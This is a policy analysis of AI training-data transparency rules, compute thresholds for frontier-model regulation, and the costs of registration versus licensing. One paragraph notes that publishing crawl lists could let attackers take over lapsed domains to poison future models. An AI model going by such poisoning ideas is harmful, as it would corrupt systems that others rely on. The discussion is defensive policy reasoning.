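The most systematic evidence on compliance comes from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out 242 measures for grading the EU summaries, with overall grades for transparency and usefulness. Transparency reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness reflects whether people can find and understand it well enough to act on it. An exhaustive search had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, more than five months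 after the duty took effect. OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none in March, as Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*.

The number of public summaries rose once the Commission could impose fines. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) appeared on 7 August. The running list in the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* has since reached 80 summaries, with another 46 models that seem to need one but don't have it. The count of 46 is preliminary. For instance, it includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which might not need its own summary if OpenAI built it from a model that already has one.

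The lab has graded 64 of the 80 summaries. For usefulness, 11 got a B+ or better, 26 got a C or C+, and 27 got a D+ or worse. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI scored above C+ for transparency or C for usefulness. The best grades went mostly to small or publicly funded European projects, such as Pleias in France and the Swiss AI Initiative. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got the same grades as its earlier one for GPT-5.2, so the threat of fines seems to have increased the number of summaries without improving their quality.

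The lab assigned these grades itself, and they don't establish that anyone broke the law. Its staff openly want fuller disclosure, and they can't see the training data, so a polished but false summary could score well. But some of the omissions they report are easy to check against the form. In August they found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Most providers that used Common Crawl didn't say which edition. Some wording left it unclear whether a company had done anything, as when Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter out illegal content.

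Later that month the Commission used its new powers under the AI Act for the first time. It asked more than 30 companies, including developers that had published no summary, how they comply with European copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Companies that don't answer can face fines.

The summaries published in California are often vaguer. Popular AI reports that OpenAI covered all its systems on one page and sorted the data into broad groups such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data. OpenAI says that it began collecting data around 2018 and that it takes steps to "reduce the amount of personal information in our training datasets". A reader can't tell from this how much personal information remains or whose it is. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026)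 compares this page with two others. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, though it admitted that it might be training on copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every topic. Even so, none of the three was specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

### Trade secrets, security and billions of items

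Developers object most strongly to revealing trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, argues its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Finding good data takes time and money, and a competitor that learned where xAI found its data could save both.

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* replies that developers all start from much the same body of public data. If so, a list of popular websites would teach competitors very little. The valuable secrets are more likely to be how a developer filters data, in what proportions it mixes sources, and which unusual collections it has bought. The EU form therefore leaves out the exact mixture and the names of licensed collections. xAI's argument is stronger against AB 2013, which requires disclosure of sources or owners without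 that exception. Developers also have a legal reason for secrecy, since a detailed summary could help data owners sue them. Some people propose offering legal protection in return for disclosure.

A public record could also help attackers corrupt future models. Someone who knew which obscure websites a developer copies could buy a lapsed domain and fill it with text designed to corrupt the next model. A list of only the largest domains would help such an attacker less than a complete one, because well-known sites are harder to take over. Publishing the list only after training also protects the model it describes, but not later models if the developer copies the same sites again.

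The burden on developers depends heavily on the form of disclosure. A list of web addresses for 5 billion images, at 100 bytes each, would take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Working out who owns each image is the hard part, because copyright arises without registration and the same photograph may appear on hundreds of sites under different names. The CLEAR Act limits the duty to registered works, which shortens the list, but a developer would still have to match files against official records that mostly consist of titles and names.

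Individual queries avoid this because the owner supplies the work and the developer only has to search for it. Searching for an exact copy takes little effort once the developer has an index. Finding a cropped photograph or a translated chapter is harder, and a large publisher might ask about thousands of works at once.

The burden of preparing summaries is a weak excuse. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that if small projects can fill in the EU form well, well-funded companies can too. The comparison is a little unfair, because some of those projects deliberately trained on openly licensed material, which is easier to describe and less likely to provoke a lawsuit. But a company that runs its own crawler should still find it easy to name the crawler.

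### Compelled speech and xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013's first deadline. It claims that the act forces it to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague to follow. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the act against it while the case continued.

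The free-speech claim depends largely on how strictly the courts review the act. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), American governments have been fairly free to require businesses to state plain facts about what they sell, provided the requirement isn't unjustified or too burdensome. The Knight Institute wants the court to apply a relaxed test of this kind. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive and which would require California to prove a compelling interest and show that the act is tightly fitted to it.

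Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, applied an intermediate test and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. But he also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). That possibility wasn't enough for an injunction, but it makes the ruling a smaller victory for California than the headlines suggested.

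xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later. California told the court that the act requires only general descriptions, and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. This is a reasonable worry, since a state could use the same argument to demand facts about almost any part of a business.

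In 2024 the same court sided with Musk's social network X against another California law, which required social networks to report how they defined categories like hate speech. That precedent gives xAI only limited support, because describing a dataset doesn't require a company to take a position on a political dispute. The appeal concerns only the injunction, so Bernal would still have to decide the constitutional claims whichever way the court rules.

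The TRAIN Act would probably be easier to defend against both of xAI's main complaints, because the developer would answer one copyright owner in confidence and publish nothing. xAI has published summaries for at least two of its Grok models under the EU's rule. That weakens any claim that describing its data in general terms would destroy the data's value, but it doesn't weaken xAI's objection to naming the owners of data it has licensed.

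## Whether a compute threshold catches the right training runs

The EU asks for a training-data summary from nearly every provider of a general-purpose model, but a registry or licence for the largest training runs is meant to leave most models out. It therefore needs a test for which models to cover. The EU and all three American states chose a compute threshold.

### Why legislators chose computation

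A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before starting it, but nobody can test the model until it has been trained. Large runs are also expensive, so a compute threshold leaves out students, most start-ups and almost every business that only uses AI.

The computation used to train a model has also tracked its ability fairly well. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that researchers found "scaling laws", under which a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers add computation and data. A regulator could therefore estimate a model's ability from those inputs and monitor the few companies with enough chips for large training runs.

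Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has in effect tested the link between training computation and scores on standard tests (benchmarks). It took models whose training computation it knew, estimated that computation from their benchmark scores, and was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to tell GPT-4 from a model a hundred times smaller, but not to determine which side of a threshold a model falls on. Epoch didn't use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores may depend less on training.

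The 10^26 FLOP threshold appeared in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), most of the bill's supporters meant it to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. The threshold never corresponded to a known level of danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that need closer evaluation.

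### How a smaller run can produce a better model

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024, scores 2.16, slightly ahead of the much larger GPT-4.5 at 2.09. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train and that o1-mini probably took less than 10^25. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore have caught GPT-4.5 but probably missed o1-mini, even though o1-mini scores higher. The benchmarks favour o1-mini somewhat, because they lean towards mathematics and reasoning, which it was built for.

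Better algorithms and data account for much of the change. Ho and colleagues describe the relationship with a simple equation:

ability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much ability a model gains from extra computation, and b measures the quality of its algorithms and data. Across three families of Llama models, k averages 0.168, and among leading models, b rises by about 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a given ability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 (no fall) to 50, mainly because k differs so much between the families.

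Other estimates also vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a factor of 2 to 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher figure by looking only at developers who reach an ability that someone else already has.

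*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), however, attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that save more computation in larger runs: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. If that is right, a developer with few chips can't get the full saving, and computation remains a better guide than the headline rates suggest. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates to 10^23, which is still below every threshold for frontier models.

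Distillation lets a developer skip much of the computation by training a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Epoch gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 3 per cent of the computation. A company that distils its own large model would still come under the state laws because it trained the teacher. But a company that paid for access to another company's model and trained a student on its answers could get much of that model's ability with a very small FLOP count.

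Reinforcement learning may also make total compute a less reliable measure of a model's ability. When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, about 99 per cent of a model's training computation went into learning to predict text. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by 2025 observers put the share of later training, which includes reinforcement learning, at 10 to 20 per cent. New York and Illinois count this later training, but they count every operation equally, and an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add far more ability than one spent on learning to predict text.

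Training thresholds do not count the computation a model uses to perform a task. Yet a reasoning model does better on many tasks when it can reason for longer, and dozens of small models can share a large task. Running models is also becoming much cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

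The 13-fold figure describes the price of using models, so it can't be applied directly to a training threshold. Some of the fall may also reflect shrinking profit margins. Prices fall 75-fold a year when an ability is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up. An ability too expensive for most criminals when it first appears may therefore be one they can afford a year later.

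### What a fixed threshold misses after two years

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP at a cost of $100 million. Two years later a developer could get the same ability from a smaller run on cheaper chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that a dollar buys 49 per cent more chip performance each year, or 2.2 times as much after two years.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | FLOP needed after two years | Cost of the run |
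|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | $11 million |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | $1.3 million |
| 10-fold | 10^24 | $450,000 |
| 50-fold | 4 × 10^22 | $18,000 |

All four runs would fall below the American thresholds, and only the first would still exceed the EU's. If the rate is 6, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a medium-sized company could pay for the run.

Meanwhile, the largest runs grow about fivefold a year, according to Epoch. If they start at the threshold of 10^26, they reach 2.5 × 10^27 after two years, 25 times the threshold. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, 25 times the computation adds 0.168 × ln(25), or about 0.54, and the best models improve by about 0.55 a year. So the best model below the threshold would be roughly a year behind the best model overall, if its developer had equally good algorithms and data. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*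 similarly reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

How much this matters depends on what the law is for. A threshold of 10^26 would still let a government learn about the newest abilities, since they will mostly appear first in runs far above it. But if the government wants to know everyone who has a particular dangerous ability, it would lose track within two years, and probably sooner.

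### How many models a threshold covers

Epoch's list, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. It includes only two above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its conservative and aggressive assumptions gave ranges of 10 to 80 models for 2027 and 61 to 528 for 2030. The counts cover notable public models and exclude retrained versions of existing ones.

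Two hundred models would be a lot for a licensing office to test individually. The number would matter much less in New York, which registers companies, because a single company may train dozens of models. By May 2025, Epoch already knew of at least 324 models that had likely reached 10^23 FLOP, the lower threshold that McKernon and colleagues suggested.

### What counts as one run

A threshold also requires someone to decide which operations belong to a run. Suppose a developer plans a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Two-thirds of the way through, staff find that some of the data were corrupt, go back to a copy of the model saved at the halfway point and continue from there. The chips will have performed 1.05 × 10^26 operations by the end, but only 9 × 10^25 of them contributed to the finished model. The developer has crossed a threshold of 10^26 only if the law counts the discarded work.

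Ball and Ramakrishnan list cases that are harder for a compute threshold to handle. Developers use existing models to write training data for new ones, and the law could count that computation or ignore it. A model that kept learning from its users would never finish training, and if the law counted all its computation, almost any popular model of this kind would eventually cross the threshold. A developer might also use a covered model to find a more efficient design, then train a successor with far fewer operations.

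Developers can also merge two models by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no computation. If each model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the merged model could count as 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP or almost none, depending on whether the rule includes the compute used to train the original models.

When one company adapts another's model, regulators have to decide whose computation counts. If a company downloads an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and trains it further with 2 × 10^25, the total exceeds 10^26, although neither company has performed that many operations. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original computation. The company in this example used less than a quarter, so it would not become a provider. The rule is easy to apply, but a small amount of well-chosen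 reinforcement learning can change a model more than a large amount of ordinary training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that legislators can settle all these questions, but worry that states will settle them differently and that developers will arrange their accounts to stay just under the threshold. New York and Illinois have so far avoided the first problem by using the same wording.

### What cloud providers could report

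Companies that rent out chips could report how many each customer used and for how long, so a government doesn't have to rely entirely on a developer's own count of its training compute.

Those records set an upper limit on the size of a run. If a customer rents 20,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, the chips can perform at most 1.6 × 10^26 operations. At a more realistic 40 per cent of that speed, they would perform 6.2 × 10^25. A provider can therefore often show that a customer stayed below 10^26 operations, but rarely that one exceeded it. Reports would be most useful for finding developers who should have registered but didn't, since an official could ask any unregistered customer with a large bill what it had used the chips for.

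A customer could split its work between compute providers, so the government would have to combine their reports. Officials would also need to distinguish training a model from running it for users. Ordinary training keeps the chips steadily busy, while demand from users tends to rise and fall during the day. Reinforcement learning blurs this difference because the model spends much of the time generating answers, as it does when serving users.

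The largest developers often own their machines, so no independent provider can report on them. SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch. At 40 per cent of full speed, it could perform 10^26 operations in about two days. A government would have to get its figures for such sites from chip makers or electricity companies, or inspect the buildings.

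Cloud reports will also become less useful for smaller runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if algorithms improve threefold a year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. If they improve tenfold a year, it would have taken 100. Too many customers rent that many chips for officials to question them all.

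### Thresholds that move

Regulators could fix this by updating the threshold regularly, and Caputo notes that the AI Act requires the Commission to keep its criteria up to date. But to keep covering only the largest runs, a threshold of 10^26 would have to rise to 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. To keep covering the same ability, it would have to fall to 10^24 over the same period if the computation needed drops tenfold a year. These figures differ by a factor of 2,500, so legislators first have to decide whether the threshold should track the largest runs or a particular danger.

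A law could set its threshold relative to the largest training run, covering every run at least a tenth that size. Historically, about three notable models a year have met that test, and Epoch's central projection for 2030 is 11. A developer planning a run couldn't tell whether the law covered it, because competitors keep the size of their runs secret. The government would have to publish the threshold each year, and it would need something like a registry to calculate it.

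### Tests of capability

A law could instead cover any model that shows a dangerous ability, as President Trump's 2026 order does for hacking. Caputo explains that the AI Act can also treat a model as posing systemic risk because of its measured abilities or a decision by the Commission, even if its training used less than 10^25 FLOP. That would let the Commission apply the systemic-risk rules to a model like o1-mini.

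Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, companies have a reason not to test for one. Governments currently learn most of what they know about these dangers from the companies' own tests. Congress or a state could remove the incentive not to test by making the tests compulsory, but it would then have to say who must run them, and would probably decide that by the amount of computation used in training.

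### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that build the most advanced models instead of trying to identify which models are dangerous. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Nobody would have to decide where one training run ends and another begins. A covered company would report at regular intervals on whatever it was training, storing or using, and also before any step likely to bring a large gain in ability.

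This also covers dangers that don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or connect a capable model with little biology knowledge to a weaker model with a lot of it.

A developer could try to split its spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for when to treat companies under common control as one. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious.

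The $1 billion threshold would probably have missed Anthropic in 2023, when it was already one of the leading developers, and would easily cover it now. The company spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, though some of this paid for serving customers and the figures leave out salaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need less frequent revision than a compute threshold. They are probably right about the leading companies, which will stay above $1 billion, but spending is growing so fast that many less advanced companies could soon pass it too.

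The more serious weakness is that a compute threshold may miss dangerous models trained with little compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no "very good answer" for risky models built by companies behind the frontier, other than making society more resilient.

| Test | Whom it would wrongly include | Whom it would omit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^26 FLOP | In time, developers of large but unremarkable models | Makers of small reasoning models and distilled models |
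| Threshold that rises with the largest runs | Few | Developers who match last year's best models, including open-weight ones |
| Threshold that falls as algorithms improve | Universities, start-ups and ordinary businesses | Companies that get most of a model's ability from computation at the time of use |
| Capability test | Researchers whose model does well on the test but poorly in practice | Developers who avoid testing |
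| Revenue above $500 million, combined with 10^26 FLOP | Established firms with one large model well behind the frontier | Start-ups with billions from investors and little to sell |
| Research spending above $1 billion | Big spenders with mediocre models | Frugal developers; probably Anthropic in 2023 |

Combining tests removes some of these errors. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 applies above 10^25 FLOP to companies with either high AI revenue or high research spending, so it would cover the start-up funded by investors. It would still miss a small company with a cheap but dangerous model. Only a capability test is likely to find that company.

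A mistake about whom to cover does less harm in a registry than in a licensing system. 10^26 FLOP is therefore a tolerable threshold for requiring a short filing, as long as legislators revise it, but a poor basis for deciding who may train a model.

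## What compliance costs, and whether it keeps competitors out

The most familiar way a rule can keep competitors out of a market is by imposing a fixed cost, which is the same for a small company as for a large one. If two developers each pay a lawyer the same fee to fill in a form, the smaller one spends a larger share of its revenue. Registration and licensing both impose fixed costs, though a licence application usually needs far more evidence than a registration filing.

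Licensing causes most of the delay. A developer waiting for permission has to keep paying its staff while the new model earns nothing. Registration causes no delay if the developer can file and keep working, although a notice period, such as the 30 days in the CLEAR Act, would cause some.

Uncertainty about approval matters most to a company with one product. Suppose a start-up spends $100 million on a model that it expects to bring in $150 million after running costs. If there is a one-in-three chance that the regulator will refuse approval, the expected income falls to $100 million and investors can expect no profit. A large company may face the same odds on each model, but it can spread the risk over several. Registration avoids this risk if the authority must accept every complete and truthful filing. The developer is then uncertain only about whether the law covers its model.

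An open-weight developer also can't carry out some duties that continue after release, because it can't see who is using copies of its model, switch those copies off or install a fix on them. A licence that required lasting safeguards would therefore exclude such a developer, however much money it had. A registry would not exclude it unless legislators added something like Hadfield's off-switch.

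### The Commerce Department's estimate

The Commerce Department estimated the cost of reporting in September 2024, when it proposed a regulation under President Biden's order. The regulation never took effect. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), a company would email the department every quarter if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a very large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The department would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would not have to wait for approval.

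The department expected that between zero and 15 companies would newly have to report, and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. That is 333 hours each if there are 15 companies, or about two months' work for one person, and 1,000 hours each if there are five. If an hour of engineers' and lawyers' time costs $200 on average, each company would pay between $67,000 and $200,000 a year.

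CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include several of the largest technology companies, objected that quarterly reports were too heavy a burden. It asked for one or two reports a year and 60 days to answer questions. Some of the deadlines were tight. A company would have had 14 days to finish an incomplete filing and seven to answer follow-up questions. Once it had nothing left to report, it would still have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

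The estimate covers answering the department's questions but not testing a model, which is likely to cost much more. Under the proposal, a company would have reported the results of its tests, but a licensing authority would probably require particular tests, checked by outsiders.

### Three training runs and a 90-day wait

The effect of these costs depends on the developer's size. Suppose three companies each carry out one training run a year, and the runs cost $5 million, $100 million and $1 billion. Filing costs each company $67,000 a year, the lower of the two figures above. Suppose also that a fuller programme, of the kind a licence might require, costs each company $2 million a year, which might pay for five staff, an outside auditor and some specialist testers. The real cost could be several times higher.

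Now suppose each company also has to wait 90 days between finishing its model and releasing it. Each company's investors expect a return of 15 per cent a year. Without the wait, the model would have a year before a better one replaced it, and in that year it would earn twice its training cost, after deducting running costs. The wait shortens that year by 90 days.

| | $5 million run | $100 million run | $1 billion run |
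|---|---|---|---|
| Filing, as a share of the run's cost | 1.3% | 0.07% | 0.007% |
| Fuller programme, as a share of the run's cost | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Return owed to investors for 90 days | $185,000 | $3.7 million | $37 million |
| Earnings lost in 90 days | $2.5 million | $49 million | $493 million |

Filing is a small cost for all three. Even if the Commerce Department's estimate was ten times too low, filing would take less than 1 per cent of the budget for the $100 million run. But the fuller programme would be ruinous for the smallest developer and barely noticeable for the largest.

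The three-month wait costs each company about 53 per cent of what it spent on training, so it is proportionally no more expensive for a small developer. The largest developer loses $530 million, 265 times what it pays for the fuller programme, so it has good reason to care more about deadlines than about paperwork. But a small company may not survive the wait. A start-up that spends $3 million a month and has $30 million left would use up 30 per cent of its money, while an established company could cover its expenses from sales of its existing models.

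The lost earnings depend on how quickly a model loses value. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of a given ability falls 13-fold a year. At that rate it falls 47 per cent in 90 days, so the developer might have to sell its model at about half the planned price. This probably overstates the loss, because part of the fall comes from cheaper chips and better software, which the developer could also use after waiting.

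Having to wait before training could also leave a developer paying for idle chips. A 90-day wait would double the chip bill for a 90-day run if the developer had already reserved the chips and they stood idle. A large company could use the chips to serve customers in the meantime, but a start-up might have no other work for them.

Under today's thresholds, the smallest run would incur none of these costs. If $100 million buys 10^26 operations, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24, which is half the EU's threshold and a twentieth of the American one. But a dollar buys 49 per cent more chip performance each year, according to the Epoch figure given earlier. After two years, $5 million would buy about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, enough to trigger the EU's notification duty. A fixed threshold therefore applies to smaller companies over time, and lowering it to catch cheap but dangerous models would include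 those companies sooner.

### When the FDA replaced approval with registration

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class III devices, the riskiest, generally need clinical evidence to get approval, which costs $75 million on average. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which costs $24 million on average and takes ten months. Makers of Class I devices generally only have to register their factories. The cost figures come from a survey of 204 mostly young companies, which may have had reason to stress the burden. Even so, the figures suggest that $2 million could be much too low an estimate of the cost of an AI licence.

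Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared device types that the FDA had moved to a different class with similar types that it had not, before and after each change. When the FDA moved 12 types from Class III to Class II, the number of new companies entering rose by 600 per cent. That is about one extra company per device type every 20 months, because the starting rate was only 0.1 a year. Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, discussed an earlier draft and drew attention to the absolute numbers. The flow of new devices rose by 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5, but only about 30 per cent of the increase came from new entrants, and most came from companies that already made other devices.

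The move from Class II to Class I is the closest parallel to replacing a licence with a registry. New entry, which Rogers measured by patents, rose by 72 per cent, and the price of outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32 per cent. Rogers used a language model to match devices to procedures. When expert coders did the matching instead, the estimated fall in price was only about 14 per cent.

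After the move from Class III to Class II, the companies with the least FDA experience submitted about 850 per cent more new devices, compared with about 50 per cent more for the most experienced. The first figure is so high partly because inexperienced companies had submitted very few before, but the difference still fits the complaint that the approval process favours companies that already know how to get through it.

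These results are good evidence that approval deters newcomers much more than registration does. They are weaker evidence about how safe a lightly regulated AI industry would be. Serious injuries fell when the FDA moved devices from Class II to Class I, and Rogers thinks this happened because manufacturers lost a legal defence and had more to fear from lawsuits. But the FDA had picked devices with good safety records, and many of them had been on sale for decades, far longer than any frontier model. Rogers estimates that a device type has to be about 30 years old before moving it from Class III to Class II no longer makes it less safe, and about 63 years old for a move from Class II to Class I.

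Approval can also hold back the leading company more than its competitors. Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first company to introduce a new kind of high-risk device spent 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer in approval than the companies that followed. The delay added at least 7 per cent to the total cost of bringing the device to market. The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference, but approval was quicker once the FDA had published objective guidelines. In AI, the company that goes first is usually one of the largest, so a slow first review might help its competitors catch up. A start-up with a new kind of model would face the same delay.

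### What bank charters show about entry

*The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2018) isolates the effect of an entry barrier better than almost any study of AI could. In the nineteenth-century United States, anyone who founded a national bank had to raise a minimum amount of capital, which doubled in towns with more than 6,000 inhabitants. Using bank records from 1867 to 1904, the study compared towns that a new census put just above that threshold with towns just below it. Since the towns were otherwise much alike, any later differences between them were probably due to the rule.

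Over the following decade, the towns above the line gained 0.25 to 0.3 fewer national banks on average, a large effect given that most of the towns had only one or two. Existing banks' lending grew by 13 to 15 percentage points less over the same period, when average growth was about 27 per cent. Lending slowed even in towns where the number of banks stayed the same, so banks seem to have lent less because they no longer had to worry about a new competitor. Farm output per person was also lower.

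But the protected banks took fewer risks and failed less often. Carlson and colleagues estimate the difference in failure rates at about 5 percentage points. That is larger than the average failure rate of 4 per cent, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. A government that wanted AI developers to be cautious might accept some loss of competition in return.

The higher capital requirement applied only to new banks. An AI licensing law would have a similar effect if it let companies keep selling their existing models without review while newcomers had to apply. Legislators could avoid this by requiring review of existing models too. The comparison is weaker in other respects, because small-town banks faced only local competition, and new banks had to raise a known sum of money rather than persuade an official.

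When fewer firms enter a market, regulation is not always the main cause. Founders opened more than 130 new American banks a year between 1976 and 2009, but only four in total from 2010 to 2015. Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, modelled where and when new banks had opened in the past and concluded that at least 75 per cent of the decline would have happened even without the new rules introduced after the financial crisis, although many people blamed those rules. Low interest rates and a weak economy had made new banks unprofitable. Existing banks had also largely stopped expanding into new areas, although some of the new rules did not apply to them.

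CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Improve the Bank Charter Application Process* (2025) blames the licensing process for the fall in new banks. It reports that regulators approved 144 new banks a year between 2000 and 2007 but only 71 in total between 2010 and 2023, and none in four of those years. Entry stayed low long after the economy recovered, which supports this explanation, but interest rates, another possible cause, were also low for most of that time.

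The application fee is a very small part of the cost of opening a bank. Adams and Gramlich give a median state filing fee of $3,000 and a median minimum capital of $1.5 million. Founders also had to follow the business plan they had given the federal deposit insurer, for a period that rose from three years to seven in 2009. The conditions of an AI licence would probably also cost far more than the application.

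### How a privacy law helped Google

A rule can also favour large companies by changing what their customers do. The EU began enforcing its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, on 25 May 2018. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 websites used through that year for services such as advertising, hosting and counting visitors. One week after enforcement began, the websites were using about 15 per cent fewer vendors.

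Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage shares. Ten equal companies would score 1,000 and a monopoly 10,000. The index for web vendors rose from 146 to 171 within a week, an increase of 17 per cent. Google and Facebook accounted for nearly all the increase, and concentration among the remaining vendors fell slightly. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one kept Google's 98.9 per cent of the time. They may have thought that a large vendor offered a better product or was less likely to get them into legal trouble.

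By the end of 2018 the index had returned to its starting level, except in advertising, where it was still 6 per cent higher. The recovery is hard to interpret. The market was growing anyway, and regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying about enforcement. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose.

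This evidence matters for the registry that McKernon and colleagues designed, because customers would have to check that the models they used were registered. A cautious hospital might drop a little-known developer and stay with a famous one, even if both had registered. The effect would probably be smaller than under the privacy law, because a hospital could look up a model in a few seconds, while a website could not easily tell whether a vendor handled personal data lawfully. Customers would be more likely to drop little-known developers under a vague duty, such as a requirement to take reasonable care in choosing a model.

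### Concentration that exists already

The AI industry became concentrated without licensing. In 2024 the Commerce Department estimated that at most 15 companies had passed its thresholds for models and clusters, all of which it described as well-resourced technology companies. The cluster threshold corresponds to about 100,000 chips. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $3 billion, and the assumed $2 million compliance programme would add less than 0.1 per cent to that.

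Capital and chips also come from a small group of companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out most of the cloud capacity that start-ups use. Those three have invested in developers they supply: Microsoft in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic. Established developers have data that newcomers lack, including records of how millions of people use their products, and they can more easily afford copyrighted material.

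A newcomer with enough money can still enter the market. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by mid-2025 the company had one of only two models on Epoch's list trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A $67,000 filing would not have stopped it, though a long wait for permission could have slowed it.

The banking study suggests that one more barrier can do harm even in a market that is already concentrated, since losing a fraction of a competitor mattered so much in towns with one or two banks. Five companies with equal market shares have a concentration index of 2,000, and a sixth equal company would lower it to 1,667. A rule that discouraged only one serious entrant could therefore have a large effect.

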